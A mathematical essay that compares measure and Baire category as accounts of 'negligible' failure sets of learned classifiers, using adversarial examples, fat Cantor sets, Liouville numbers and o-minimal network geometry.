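# Rare but persistent failure regions of learned models: measure and category as accounts of negligible sets

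## Failure sets and two meanings of "negligible"

A learned model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "car" or "ostrich". Good classifiers label nearly every test picture correctly, but they usually still fail on some pictures, and a few of those are very close to pictures that the same model labels correctly. Adversarial examples are the best-known case. Someone alters a picture so slightly that a person notices no change, but the model now returns the wrong label.

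People call such failures "negligible", a word that could have either of two standard mathematical meanings. In measure theory, which underlies probability, a set is negligible when it has measure zero, so a random point has probability zero of landing in it. In topology, which studies nearness and limits and needs no probabilities, a set is negligible when it is meagre. This second notion, called Baire category, dates to René Baire's work of 1899 and is unrelated to category theory in algebra. *Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) is a book-length comparison of the two notions. They obey many of the same rules, but some sets are small in one sense and large in the other.

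### The failure set and its probability

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe a classification problem with a space X of possible inputs, a function c that gives the correct label of each input, and a classifier f. The failure set is the set of inputs on which f and c disagree:

E = {x in X : f(x) ≠ c(x)}

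The definition rests on the explicit assumption that every input has exactly one correct label, such as the one a human viewer would give. If people disagree about a picture's label, or the picture is only visual noise, membership in E has no clear meaning.

The input distribution μ gives the probability of drawing an input from any part of X. The error rate is μ(E), the probability that a random input lies in the failure set E, and engineers estimate it by the share of wrong answers on a test set. The error rate depends on both μ and the model. A classifier that fails only on photographs of fog has a low error rate in a dry climate and a high one on a foggy coast, even though E is the same in both places.

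Researchers define an adversarial example x′, made by slightly changing an input x, in three ways. Some require only that the model's answer change, f(x′) ≠ f(x). Others require that the new answer differ from the correct label of the original, f(x′) ≠ c(x). A third group requires that x′ lie in the failure set, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that these definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter the true label. But only the third definition guarantees that the model is wrong about x′, because even a perfect classifier changes its answer when an input crosses a true boundary between classes.

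### Null sets and meagre sets

The unit interval, all real numbers from 0 to 1, is enough to show every definition at work.

A set is null if, for any ε > 0, countably many intervals of total length less than ε cover it. ("Countably many" means that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end.) The rational numbers (fractions) are null. If we list those in the unit interval as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and put an interval of length ε/4 around q₁, ε/8 around q₂, ε/16 around q₃ and so on, halving each time, the lengths add up to ε/2, which is less than ε. In higher dimensions, boxes and volume replace intervals and length.

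For a distribution μ, a null set is a set A with μ(A) = 0. A distribution with a density, such as the bell curve, gives probability zero to every set of length zero. A distribution that puts half its weight on the single point ½ does not, so a failure at ½ would be negligible for uniformly random inputs but would affect half the inputs drawn from this distribution. Probability zero is a much stricter condition than rarity. If a model fails on one input in a billion, its failure set is not null, and users who send it billions of queries should expect to find the failures.

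A set is dense if it has a point in every subinterval, however short. The fractions whose denominator is a power of two are dense, since any interval longer than 1/2ⁿ contains a multiple of 1/2ⁿ.

A set is nowhere dense if every subinterval contains a smaller subinterval with no points of the set. For example, the points of {1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …} crowd towards 0, but there is a gap between each and the next, so even an interval that starts at 0 contains a smaller one with no points of the set. Being nowhere dense is a stronger condition than not being dense. The left half of the unit interval is not dense in the whole interval, because it misses the right half, but it is not nowhere dense either, because it leaves no gaps in the left half.

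A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The rationals are meagre because there are countably many of them and each single point is nowhere dense. A comeagre set, or residual set, is the complement of a meagre set. The irrationals are an example. Older books use "first category" for meagre.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) motivates treating countable unions of small sets as small. He starts from sets that are dense and also open, meaning that each point of the set lies in some interval wholly inside it. Every subinterval contains points of such a set, so it is natural to regard the set as large and its complement, which is nowhere dense, as small. Countable unions of null sets are null. To get a topological notion of smallness with the same property, one also counts all countable unions of nowhere dense sets as small.

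Two rules then hold for null sets and meagre sets alike:

- Any subset of a negligible set is negligible.
- The union of countably many negligible sets is negligible.

Any subset of a meagre set is meagre, and so is any countable union of meagre sets, because a countable collection of countable unions is still one countable union. Null sets have the same two properties. To show that a countable union of null sets is null, we can cover the first set with intervals of total length below ε/2, the second with intervals of total length below ε/4, the third below ε/8, and so on, for any ε > 0. Together, these intervals cover the union and have total length below ε. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these two properties a σ-ideal if it also contains the empty set.

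These rules make either notion usable for failures. If an engineer sorts a model's mistakes into a list of kinds, even an infinite one, and shows that each kind is negligible, then the whole failure set is negligible too. Weaker notions of smallness don't guarantee this. Single points are nowhere dense, but countably many of them make up the rationals, which are dense. "Length at most one thousandth" fails even for finitely many sets, because a thousand such sets can fill the unit interval.

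Measure requires a distribution, or at least a volume, and assigns each failure set a number, so one set can be ten times as probable as another. Category can be applied knowing only which sequences converge, but it classifies a set as negligible or not, without a numerical scale for comparing sets.

### Why category needs the Baire category theorem

The two rules are not enough, because the family of all sets also satisfies them. A notion of "negligible" is useful only if the whole space is not negligible. Tel Aviv University's *Measure and category* (2013) calls a σ-ideal "proper" when it does not contain the whole space. The null sets on the line form a proper σ-ideal because, by a theorem of Émile Borel, intervals that cover an interval have total length at least as great as its own, so no interval is null.

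The corresponding result for category is the Baire category theorem. *Baire category and open mapping* (Hanche-Olsen, 2006) states the theorem in the form that no non-empty complete metric space is meagre in itself. A metric space is a set with a distance between its points, and it is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. In a complete metric space, no non-empty open set is meagre, and every comeagre set is dense.

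The proof on the line is short. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be nowhere dense sets and I any interval. Because A₁ is nowhere dense, I contains a closed, bounded interval I₁ that misses A₁. Likewise, I₁ contains a closed interval I₂ that misses A₂, and so on. These nested intervals have a point in common. That point lies in I and in none of the sets Aₙ, so their union does not cover I.

The proof uses completeness in its last step. Belot points out that without completeness an entire space can be meagre. The rationals, taken as a space in their own right, are an example, because each point is nowhere dense and there are only countably many points. Every failure set in that space would count as negligible, including one that contained every input. The proof fails for the rationals because its nested intervals can close in on √2/2, which is not in the space.

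Belot's opposite example is the whole numbers. Each is isolated from its neighbours, so every one-point set is open and therefore not meagre. The same holds for pictures as a computer stores them, since a fixed number of pixels with a fixed number of brightness levels allows only finitely many pictures. Category is therefore useful for the usual idealisation, in which pixel values are real numbers, but not for the finite set of stored pictures.

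### Stable, widespread and durable failures

"Persistent" is as ambiguous as "negligible". At least three different properties go by that name.

A failure at x is stable if every input in some ball around x also fails, so small enough camera noise or changes of angle do not remove it. If a failure set E contains even one stable failure, it has positive volume by Borel's theorem and is not meagre by Baire's, so it is not negligible in either sense. The ball may not add to the error rate μ(E), however, because it may lie in a part of pixel space where no real photograph falls.

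Failures are widespread if most inputs have one nearby. Let E^r be the r-neighbourhood of the failure set E, meaning all inputs within distance r of E. Failures are widespread at distance r when μ(E^r) is close to 1, which can happen even when μ(E) is tiny. μ(E^r) is essentially what Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the adversarial risk, if an adversarial example is defined as a nearby member of the failure set.

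A failure is durable if it survives more data, retraining or repair. Durability is a property of the method that produces the models, so inspecting a single set E cannot reveal it.

Stability is also distinct from size. The table treats four simple subsets of the unit interval as if each were a failure set.

| Failure set E | Null | Meagre | Dense | Contains stable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
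| {1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …} | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rational numbers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Irrational numbers | no | no | yes | no |
| Interval from 0.40 to 0.41 | no | no | no | yes |

A model that failed on exactly the irrational inputs would be wrong with probability one on a uniformly random input, but none of its failures would be stable, because every irrational has rationals arbitrarily close to it.

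*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made adversarial examples famous, contains evidence on two of the three properties. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every sample they tried, in every network they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. One network, a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers, misclassified every training image after tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused only 5%. Failures were therefore widespread at a short distance from the images, but random sampling around an image rarely found one.

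To test whether the failures persist, they split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then altered test images so that a network trained on the first half misclassified them. A network with the same architecture, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of these images, against 2.4% of images altered by random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to size 0.1, the figures were 43% and 2.7%. So part of the failure set persists when a network is trained on fresh data, although at the original size the second network classified most of the altered images correctly.

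### The rational-number conjecture

These findings were puzzling because a network that does well on new images should not, it seems, have a mistake close to each of them. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues conjectured at the end of their paper that the failures have extremely low probability, so test sets seldom or never contain one, yet the set of failures is "dense (much like the rational numbers)" and so comes near virtually every test case. They added that they did not know how often such failures occur.

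Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into an explicit classifier. It decides whether a real number is positive or negative, and it is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. If test numbers are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the error rate is exactly zero because the rationals are null, and a test set of any size will show a perfect score with probability one. But there are rationals arbitrarily close to every number, so E^r is the whole interval for every r > 0, and the adversarial risk is 1 at every distance.

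This example clearly proves that a model can have a perfect test score even when failures lie close to every input. It is doubtful as a description of a neural network, and Tanay and Griffin themselves asked why and how a network would learn such a strange rule. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) raises the same doubt. Whether a network could learn such a rule depends on what functions networks can compute.

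The 2013 experiments fit the analogy with the rationals badly. Density requires failures at every distance, however small. Szegedy and colleagues found failures at particular small distances, which suggests that failures are widespread but is not direct evidence that they are dense. Their search was approximate, so closer failures may exist. Stronger evidence against the analogy comes from their enlarged changes. When they scaled the changes made for a network up to size 0.1, that network still misclassified 100% of the images. If the failures had been scattered like the rationals, moving further in the same direction should almost always have led to a correct answer.

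The rational classifier has no stable failures, because adding a little continuous random noise to a failing input makes it irrational, and so correctly classified, with probability one. On a computer that stores inputs as ordinary floating-point numbers, however, the classifier would get every non-zero input wrong, because those numbers are all rational. Later work suggests that real networks fail differently. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that researchers who measured the supposed pockets of failure in these networks found them relatively large in volume and locally continuous.

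The word "dense" has also caused confusion. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the rationals as "not dense from a topological perspective", but they are dense in the reals. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) objects to the analogy because adversarial examples "form dense regions", where "dense" seems to mean thick or solid, which is roughly what stability requires.

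The rationals are small in both measure and category, even though they are dense. Density is a weak property that a meagre set can have, but it is easy to mistake "dense" for "topologically large". The analogy with the rationals therefore separates measure from density, but not from category. To separate measure from category, a failure set would have to be null but not meagre, or meagre but not null. A dense open failure set would be comeagre, and every failure in it would be stable. Every input would have failures arbitrarily close to it, yet the set's total volume could still be as small as one likes.

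## Sets that are small in one sense and large in the other

### An open dense set of tiny length

Building a dense open failure set of tiny total length takes only a few lines. List the rational numbers in the unit interval in any order, say 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾ and so on, and call them q₁, q₂, q₃, …. Choose a whole number k and put an open interval (one without its endpoints) of length 1/2^(i+k) around each qᵢ. Let Gₖ be the part of the unit interval that these intervals cover. Their lengths add up to

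1/2^(1+k) + 1/2^(2+k) + 1/2^(3+k) + … = 1/2^k,

so the total length of Gₖ is at most 1/2^k. For k = 20 that is 1/1,048,576, just under one in a million.

A classifier that fails exactly on G₂₀ and receives uniformly random inputs has an error rate below one in a million, so it would classify 100,000 random test inputs all correctly with probability above 90%. Yet every failure is stable under small enough changes to the input, because it lies inside an open interval of failures. For example, the classifier fails at ½, the third number on the list, and at every input within about 0.00000006 of it. Every subinterval also contains failures, because it contains a rational.

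This classifier answers more than 999,999 in a million inputs correctly, but in the sense of category it is wrong on nearly every input. Any subinterval contains some qᵢ, and so also part of the interval around qᵢ, where every answer is wrong. The inputs that the classifier gets right are therefore nowhere dense, and G₂₀ is comeagre.

No correct answer of this classifier is stable, because every correct input has failures arbitrarily close to it. The Lebesgue density theorem, which Oxtoby proves for the line, concerns the share of the interval from x − h to x + h that a measurable set E fills. As h shrinks to zero, this share tends to 1 for almost every x in E and to 0 for almost every x outside E, where "almost every" means all but a null set. So failures occur at every scale around almost every correct input, but the share of the neighbourhood they fill tends to zero as the neighbourhood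 shrinks. Slight random noise would almost never produce an error, even though an unlimited search would always find one.

Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast between noise and search, but their results match a finite-resolution version of G₂₀ more closely than G₂₀ itself. In that version, most inputs lie within a fixed short distance of a failure.

### Fat Cantor sets

Now suppose that a classifier is wrong exactly where the last one was right. It fails on more than 99.9999% of inputs, but its failure set is nowhere dense. Fat Cantor sets are better-known examples of this kind. Scientific American's *A Few of My Favorite Spaces* describes the standard one, the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set:

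1. From the unit interval, remove the open middle interval of length 1/4. The pieces from 0 to 3/8 and from 5/8 to 1 remain.
2. From the middle of each piece, remove an open interval of length 1/16. Four pieces of length 5/32 remain.
3. From the middle of each of these, remove an open interval of length 1/64, and continue in the same way forever, dividing the length of the removed intervals by four at each step.

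The steps remove total lengths of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The set S of points that no step removes therefore has measure 1/2.

S is nowhere dense because the lengths of the remaining pieces shrink to zero. The website Math Counterexamples gives the length of each piece after n steps as (2ⁿ + 1)/2^(2n+1), which is below 1/2000 after ten steps. After enough steps, every piece is shorter than any given subinterval, so the subinterval must overlap a removed gap, and that overlap contains no point of S.

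The ordinary Cantor set comes instead from removing the middle third of every piece at each step. After n steps the remaining pieces have total length (2/3)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the set is both nowhere dense and null. The fat version differs only in that the proportion removed shrinks at each step. Belot adjusts these proportions to obtain nowhere dense sets of any measure below 1.

A classifier that fails exactly on S is wrong on half of all uniformly random inputs. Its failure set is still negligible by category, since S is nowhere dense, a stronger condition than being a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Each correct input lies in an open gap of S, so the classifier stays correct under any small enough change to that input. Every failing input has correct inputs arbitrarily close to it, so some arbitrarily small change removes the failure.

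By the Lebesgue density theorem, around almost every point of S, the set fills nearly all of any small enough interval, so slight random noise will usually turn one failing input into another. For the classifier that is wrong only on the rationals, the same noise would almost always turn a failing input into one it classifies correctly. A user with a noisy camera would therefore notice a difference between the two classifiers, although neither has a stable failure.

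Every input to this classifier is within 1/8 of a failure, because the largest gap between failures runs from 3/8 to 5/8. As r shrinks to zero, however, the probability μ(S^r) that an input lies within r of a failure falls towards 1/2, the error rate.

Belot also shows that a continuous change of scale can turn the ordinary Cantor set into a fat one. His construction uses a function g that rises continuously from 0 to 1 but is constant on every gap of the Cantor set. Let

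h(x) = (x + g(x))/2.

The function h is continuous and strictly increasing, and it maps the unit interval onto itself. On the gaps g is constant, so h has slope ½ there. The gaps have total length 1, so their images have total length ½, and the image of the Cantor set therefore has measure ½.

Suppose a sensor reports a quantity x and a classifier fails exactly when x is in the Cantor set. The error rate is zero if x is uniformly distributed, but one half if the rescaled quantity h(x) is. The failure set is meagre on both scales, because h preserves which sequences converge. Belot counts this invariance as a strength of category, but it also means that category cannot track an error rate.

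### Splitting the line in two

G₂₀ is not null and S does not have full measure, so the two notions can disagree even more sharply. Each set Gₖ₊₁ lies inside Gₖ, because its intervals have the same centres and half the length. Let B be the set of points that lie in all the sets G₁, G₂, G₃, …, and let A be the rest of the unit interval. Oxtoby uses this construction, on the whole line, to prove that B is null and A is meagre:

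- B lies inside Gₖ for every k, so intervals of total length 1/2^k cover it. That bound can be as small as one likes, so B is null.
- Every point of A lies outside at least one Gₖ. So A is the union of the complements of G₁, G₂, G₃, …, each of which is nowhere dense. Hence A is meagre and B is comeagre.

Belot gets the same kind of split by constructing the meagre set first, as a countable union of fat Cantor sets whose measures approach 1. The complement of this union is null.

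B contains every rational and uncountably many other numbers. If B were countable, it would be meagre, and the unit interval would be the union of two meagre sets, B and its complement, which the Baire category theorem rules out. A number x belongs to B if, for every k, it is within 1/2^(i+k+1) of some qᵢ. This means that rationals must come very close to x relative to how early they appear on the list.

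A classifier that fails exactly on B has an error rate of zero and no stable failures, but every input has failures arbitrarily close to it. The same is true of a classifier that fails exactly on the rationals. Random tests, noise and the adversarial risk don't distinguish the two classifiers. Only category does, since the rationals are meagre and B is comeagre. This difference starts to matter when an opponent can keep narrowing down an input indefinitely. A classifier that fails exactly on A is wrong with probability one, even though its failure set is negligible in the sense of category.

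The same conflict arises for any input distribution on the interval, not just the uniform one. A distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many single points, so there is a dense list of points that each have probability zero. Putting an open interval of probability less than 1/2^(i+k) around the i-th point on this list, and proceeding as before, gives a comeagre failure set with error rate zero. Belot states more generally that every probability distribution on a reasonable uncountable space gives probability zero to some comeagre set.

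Oxtoby concludes that every subset E of the line is the union of a null set (the part of E in B) and a meagre set (the part of E in A). This holds for every failure set, including one that contains all inputs. An engineer who dismissed some failures because they have probability zero and others because they are meagre could therefore approve a model that is always wrong. The rule that a countable union of negligible sets is negligible works only if "negligible" has the same meaning throughout.

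### Liouville numbers

The set B depends on the order in which one happens to list the rationals, so it may look contrived. Number theory has a more natural example. An irrational number x is a Liouville number if for every positive whole number n there is a fraction p/q, with q > 1, such that

|x − p/q| < 1/qⁿ.

One such number has the digit 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and 0 everywhere else. It begins 0.110001, and cutting it off there gives a fraction with denominator q = 10⁶. The error is slightly more than 10⁻²⁴, or 1/q⁴, so this fraction satisfies the condition for n = 3. Cutting the number off after later 1s gives fractions that satisfy the condition for larger and larger n.

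The Liouville numbers are comeagre. For each positive integer n, the union of the open intervals of radius 1/qⁿ around all fractions p/q with q > 1 is open. It is also dense because it contains every rational, so its complement is nowhere dense. A number fails to be Liouville only if it is rational or lies outside one of these unions, so the numbers that are not Liouville form a meagre set.

They are null because the same intervals have small total length when n is large. The unit interval contains q + 1 fractions with denominator q (counting repeats such as 2/4), and each has an interval of length 2/qⁿ. Summing over all denominators from 2 onwards, as Oxtoby does for a more general interval, gives at most 3/(n − 2) for n > 2. This bound tends to zero as n grows, and for every n the intervals cover all the Liouville numbers in the unit interval.

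Oxtoby proves that they are small in an even stronger sense. For s > 0, a set has s-dimensional Hausdorff measure zero if, for every ε > 0, countably many intervals shorter than ε cover it and the s-th powers of their lengths add up to less than ε. For s = 1 this is the definition of a null set. Smaller values of s make the condition harder to meet because they give short intervals more weight. When s = ½, for example, an interval of length 1/10,000 adds 1/100 to the sum.

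For every s > 0, the Liouville numbers can be covered by intervals whose lengths, raised to the power s, have an arbitrarily small sum, so their Hausdorff dimension is zero. For the intervals around the fractions, this sum is at most a fixed constant divided by ns − 2 when ns > 2, and it shrinks to zero as n increases. The ordinary Cantor set has such covers only for s above about 0.63. The Liouville numbers are therefore much smaller than the Cantor set in dimension, although in the sense of category they are almost everything and the Cantor set is negligible.

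A classifier that fails exactly on the Liouville numbers has an error rate of zero and no stable failures, but its failures are dense. The table compares it with the other imagined classifiers but leaves out durability, which is not a property of a single set.

| Failure set | Error rate on uniform inputs | Category | Failures arbitrarily close to every input | Stable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
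| G₂₀ | below one in a million | comeagre | yes | all of them |
| Smith–Volterra–Cantor set S | ½ | nowhere dense | no | none |
| A | 1 | meagre | yes | none |
| B | 0 | comeagre | yes | none |
| Liouville numbers | 0 | comeagre | yes | none |

### Why "comeagre" does not mean "almost certain"

Mathematicians call a property generic if the objects that have it form a comeagre set. A randomly chosen object can still have probability zero of having a generic property. For example, being a Liouville number is a generic property of real numbers, but a uniformly random number from the unit interval has it with probability zero. Mathlib's *Volume of the set of Liouville numbers*, part of a library of computer-checked proofs, notes that two mutually exclusive properties can both be "generic", one in the sense of category and the other in the sense of measure. The set of infinite data streams whose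 running frequencies never converge is also comeagre but has probability zero.

Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless take this step in *Information Geometry (IG) Lives at Edge or Boundary of SMG*. Their geometric theory of models with far more parameters than data partly concerns regularisers, functions that score how complex a model is. They want each collection of models with identical predictions to shrink as the permitted complexity falls, without sudden jumps upward in size. They argue that the regularisers that behave this way are comeagre among all smooth ones. In defining "generic", they write that any "randomly selected or minorly perturbed learning system" has a generic property "with absolute topological certainty".

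The claim about random selection needs a probability distribution, which Cheng and colleagues' definition does not supply. Being comeagre does not by itself constrain a set's probability, as the sets above show. Cheng and colleagues also describe meagre sets as the formal definition of "measure-zero pathologies", but S and A are both meagre and have measures ½ and 1, respectively.

The proof of the claim about small perturbations takes the set of good regularisers to be open as well as dense, but this does not guarantee that a typical small change repairs a bad regulariser. Density means that any bad regulariser can be made good by some arbitrarily small change, and openness means that a good one stays good under any sufficiently small change. The gaps of the fat Cantor set S also form an open dense set, yet a small random change to almost any point of S usually leads to another point of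 S.

Cheng and colleagues compare bad regularisers to a needle balanced on its point, which the slightest vibration knocks over. The balanced position is a single point in the space of the needle's positions, so it is both null and meagre. A fat Cantor set is also meagre, but it has positive measure, so small vibrations don't reliably move a point out of it.

Bad regularisers may well be rare. None of this shows that they are common, but proving them rare would take a separate argument about measure. Such an argument exists for smooth functions of finitely many variables. The good regularisers in the proof are Morse functions, which have no degenerate flat points like the one x³ has at 0. Sard's theorem implies that adding a linear term with random coefficients (drawn from a distribution with a density) turns any smooth function into a Morse function with probability one. Cheng and colleagues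 work in infinitely many dimensions, where this argument does not carry over directly.

Belot also reports that, for any measurable meagre set in a reasonable space, the probability distributions that give it probability zero are comeagre among all distributions. The set therefore has probability zero under a "typical" distribution, but "typical" again means comeagre, and the uniform distribution is an exception, since it gives A probability one. To use this result to support the inference for a particular model, one would have to show that the actual input distribution is not also an exception, which is the question that category was supposed to settle.

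Cheng and colleagues have a reason to use category. An infinite-dimensional space has no useful analogue of volume that stays the same when a set is shifted, so "almost every" has no obvious meaning there. Researchers on differential equations face the same problem, because the states of their systems are often whole functions. *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence* (2008) calls genericity the most standard notion of "almost always" in such spaces, but gives as its main drawback that in finite dimensions it does not match full Lebesgue measure, the ordinary notion of length or volume. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) rejects genericity as a definition of typical starting states, because it "lacks the probabilistic interpretation" and would conflict with the accepted definition in finite dimensions.

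Both papers use an alternative that Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992) developed for this purpose in *Prevalence*. A set S is shy if some probability distribution, supported on a compact set, gives probability zero to every shifted copy of S. (In finite dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded.) A property is prevalent if the objects without it form a shy set.

The distribution can be as simple as a uniform one on a line segment. For a fixed perturbation v, we add tv to a system, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the result has the good property with probability one for every starting system, the property is prevalent. This is close to what Cheng and colleagues want to say about minor perturbations, but their genericity theorem does not establish prevalence.

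*Adaptation of the generic PDE's results* notes that prevalence is hard to apply on curved spaces, because its definition relies on shifting sets and a curved space may have no natural way to do this. Another limitation is that prevalence classifies many sets as small, or shy, including every compact set in an infinite-dimensional space.

Lebesgue measure is enough for a network with finitely many weights, because in finite dimensions the shy sets are exactly the sets of Lebesgue measure zero. One can draw the starting weights at random, train the network, and directly estimate how often the trained model has a given property.

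## The shapes a trained network's failure region can take

Building the failure sets that separated measure from category took infinitely many steps, such as placing an interval around every rational number. A trained network computes its answer in a fixed number of steps, using a short list of simple functions. So for nearly all networks in use, the failure region cannot have infinitely fine detail unless the correct labels have it too.

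### Polyhedral regions

In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) describe a neuron as a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function to the total. In a feedforward network, neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. One of the simplest activation functions is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

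A neuron is active when its total is positive. The inputs that activate a first-layer neuron all lie on one side of a flat boundary (a line if the input space is a plane). If we fix which first-layer neurons are active, the matching inputs form a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. On this polyhedron, each first-layer neuron outputs either zero or a linear function of the input (plus a constant), so the second-layer totals are also linear. Each second-layer neuron therefore cuts the polyhedron along another flat boundary, and the same happens in every later layer.

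A network of N neurons has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons, so it divides its input space into at most 2^N polyhedra and is linear on each. A classifier compares its final scores, which splits each polyhedron along finitely many hyperplanes. The inputs that receive a given label therefore form a finite union of polyhedra.

Two neurons are enough for an example from Petersen and Zech's book:

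h(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

For x between 0 and ½, only the first neuron is active, and h rises from 0 to 1. Between ½ and 1, both are active, and h falls back to 0. A classifier that outputs "yes" when h(x) > 0.9 does so for x between 0.45 and 0.55. If the correct output is "yes" between 0.45 and 0.56, the failure set is the interval from 0.55 to 0.56.

Feeding h into itself repeatedly produces a sawtooth. Each extra layer doubles the number of teeth, so 20 layers with 40 neurons in total give 2¹⁹ = 524,288 teeth on the unit interval. Suppose the correct output is always "no", but this network outputs "yes" when the sawtooth exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁶. It fails on one millionth of each tooth's width, so its error rate on uniform inputs is one in a million. Yet every input is within a millionth of a failure.

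Like the sawtooth network's failures, those in the dense open set G₂₀ are rare but close to every input. However, G₂₀ has failures in every interval, however short, while the sawtooth network's failures are intervals about 2 × 10⁻¹² long, separated by gaps that contain none. The network's weights are chosen by hand, so the example shows that 40 neurons can compute such a function, not whether training would find it.

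### Tame sets

Polyhedra belong to a much wider family of sets without infinitely fine detail. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, introduce this family through o-minimal structures. An o-minimal structure is a collection of subsets of the line, the plane and every higher-dimensional space that obeys the following rules:

- Complements, finite unions and projections onto fewer coordinates of sets in the collection are also in the collection, as is the product of any such set with the line.
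- The collection contains every single point, and the sets that describe order, equality, addition and multiplication.
- The only subsets of the line in the collection are finite unions of points and intervals.

A set is definable in that structure if it belongs to the collection, and a function is definable if its graph is. "Tame" means definable in some o-minimal structure. The third rule excludes the rationals, the Cantor sets and G₂₀.

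The rule about projections makes the theory useful for networks. The graph of the composition g(f(x)) is the projection onto x and z of the points (x, y, z) with y = f(x) and z = g(y). A composition of functions from one structure therefore belongs to that structure, so a network is tame if all its components belong to the same o-minimal structure.

On the line, a tame set either contains an interval or is finite. Hence a tame subset of the line is null exactly when it is meagre, and exactly when it is nowhere dense. Bareilles and colleagues call this the Small Sets Theorem. They state it only for the line, but two of their other theorems yield a version for n dimensions:

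**A tame set in n dimensions is null if and only if it is nowhere dense, and if and only if it contains no ball.**

A set that contains a ball is neither null nor nowhere dense, so we only have to show that a tame set E containing no ball is both null and nowhere dense. We consider the case of the plane, where a ball is a disc.

We can show that E is null by cutting it with vertical lines. Each line meets E in a finite set or in a set that contains an interval. If infinitely many lines met E in a set containing an interval, their positions would form an infinite tame subset of the horizontal axis, which would contain an interval. By the Dimension Theorem, E would then be two-dimensional and contain a disc, which it does not. So only finitely many lines meet E in a set containing an interval, and those lines have total area zero. Every other line meets E in a set of length zero, so integrating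 the lengths shows that E has area zero.

The frontier of E is the set of points outside E that have points of E arbitrarily close to them. By the Small Frontier Theorem, it has a lower dimension than E, so E and its frontier together still contain no disc. Every disc therefore contains a point at a positive distance from E, and hence a smaller disc that does not meet E, so E is nowhere dense. This step fails for the rationals, because their frontier is the set of all irrationals. In higher dimensions, the argument about areas works one coordinate at a time.

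Meagreness fits into the same equivalence. Every nowhere dense set is meagre, and by the Baire category theorem a meagre set contains no ball.

### Smooth activation functions

ReLU networks are definable in the smallest of these structures, the semialgebraic sets, which are sets described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Many other activation functions involve the exponential function, which is not semialgebraic. Alex Wilkie proved that ℝ_exp, the smallest structure containing the exponential function, is o-minimal. A larger o-minimal structure, ℝ_Pfaff, also contains the antiderivative of each of its continuous functions on an interval. Bareilles and colleagues place the common activation functions as follows.

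| Activation | Formula | Definable in |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | semialgebraic sets |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | ℝ_exp |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh t | ℝ_exp |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^t) | ℝ_exp |
| Swish | t/(1 + e^(−βt)) | ℝ_exp |
| GELU | t times the probability that a standard normal variable is below t | ℝ_Pfaff |
| Arctangent | arctan t | ℝ_Pfaff |
| Sine on the whole line | sin t | no o-minimal structure |

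ℝ_Pfaff contains every function in the table except sine, so a network that combines the others is still tame. Sine is positive on infinitely many separate intervals, which the third rule forbids. Restricting sine to a bounded interval removes the problem. Bareilles and colleagues estimate from a survey of 400 activation functions that about 89% are definable in one of the standard structures and about 6% are not, because they use unrestricted sines or cosines. They were less sure about the remaining 5%.

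In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) find that the other components of modern networks, including convolutions, normalisation and the attention layers of transformers, are all definable when the network and its input have a fixed size. Recurrent networks, which reuse the same layer repeatedly, are definable only when the number of repetitions is fixed. The paper lists GELU among the functions definable in a structure called ℝ_an,exp, but its formal result covers only a common approximation that uses tanh. The exact GELU needs a structure such as ℝ_Pfaff.

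Their proof also limits how fragmented a decision region can become. For each architecture there is a number K such that, whatever the weights, the region where a given output is zero or less has at most K connected pieces. K can be very large, and for the sawtooth architecture it is above 500,000.

### Consequences for the failure set

If the model f and the correct labelling c are definable in the same o-minimal structure, then the failure set E, where they differ, is tame. If E contains a ball, the model has stable failures and E is not negligible in measure or category. Otherwise E is null and nowhere dense. For example, a classifier that outputs "positive" for x > 0 when the correct rule is x ≥ 0 fails only at 0.

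A tame failure set therefore cannot be dense and null, like that of the rational classifier, or dense with small volume, like G₂₀. If a tame failure set E is dense, its complement contains no ball. The complement is also tame, so it must be null, and the model is wrong on almost every input. If we take "dense" literally, Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture that failures are dense but extremely improbable cannot hold for such a model when the input distribution has a density.

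Almost all failures are also stable. The unstable failures form a tame set, and this set contains no ball because every point in a ball of failures is stable. The set is therefore null and nowhere dense. The same argument applies to unstable correct answers.

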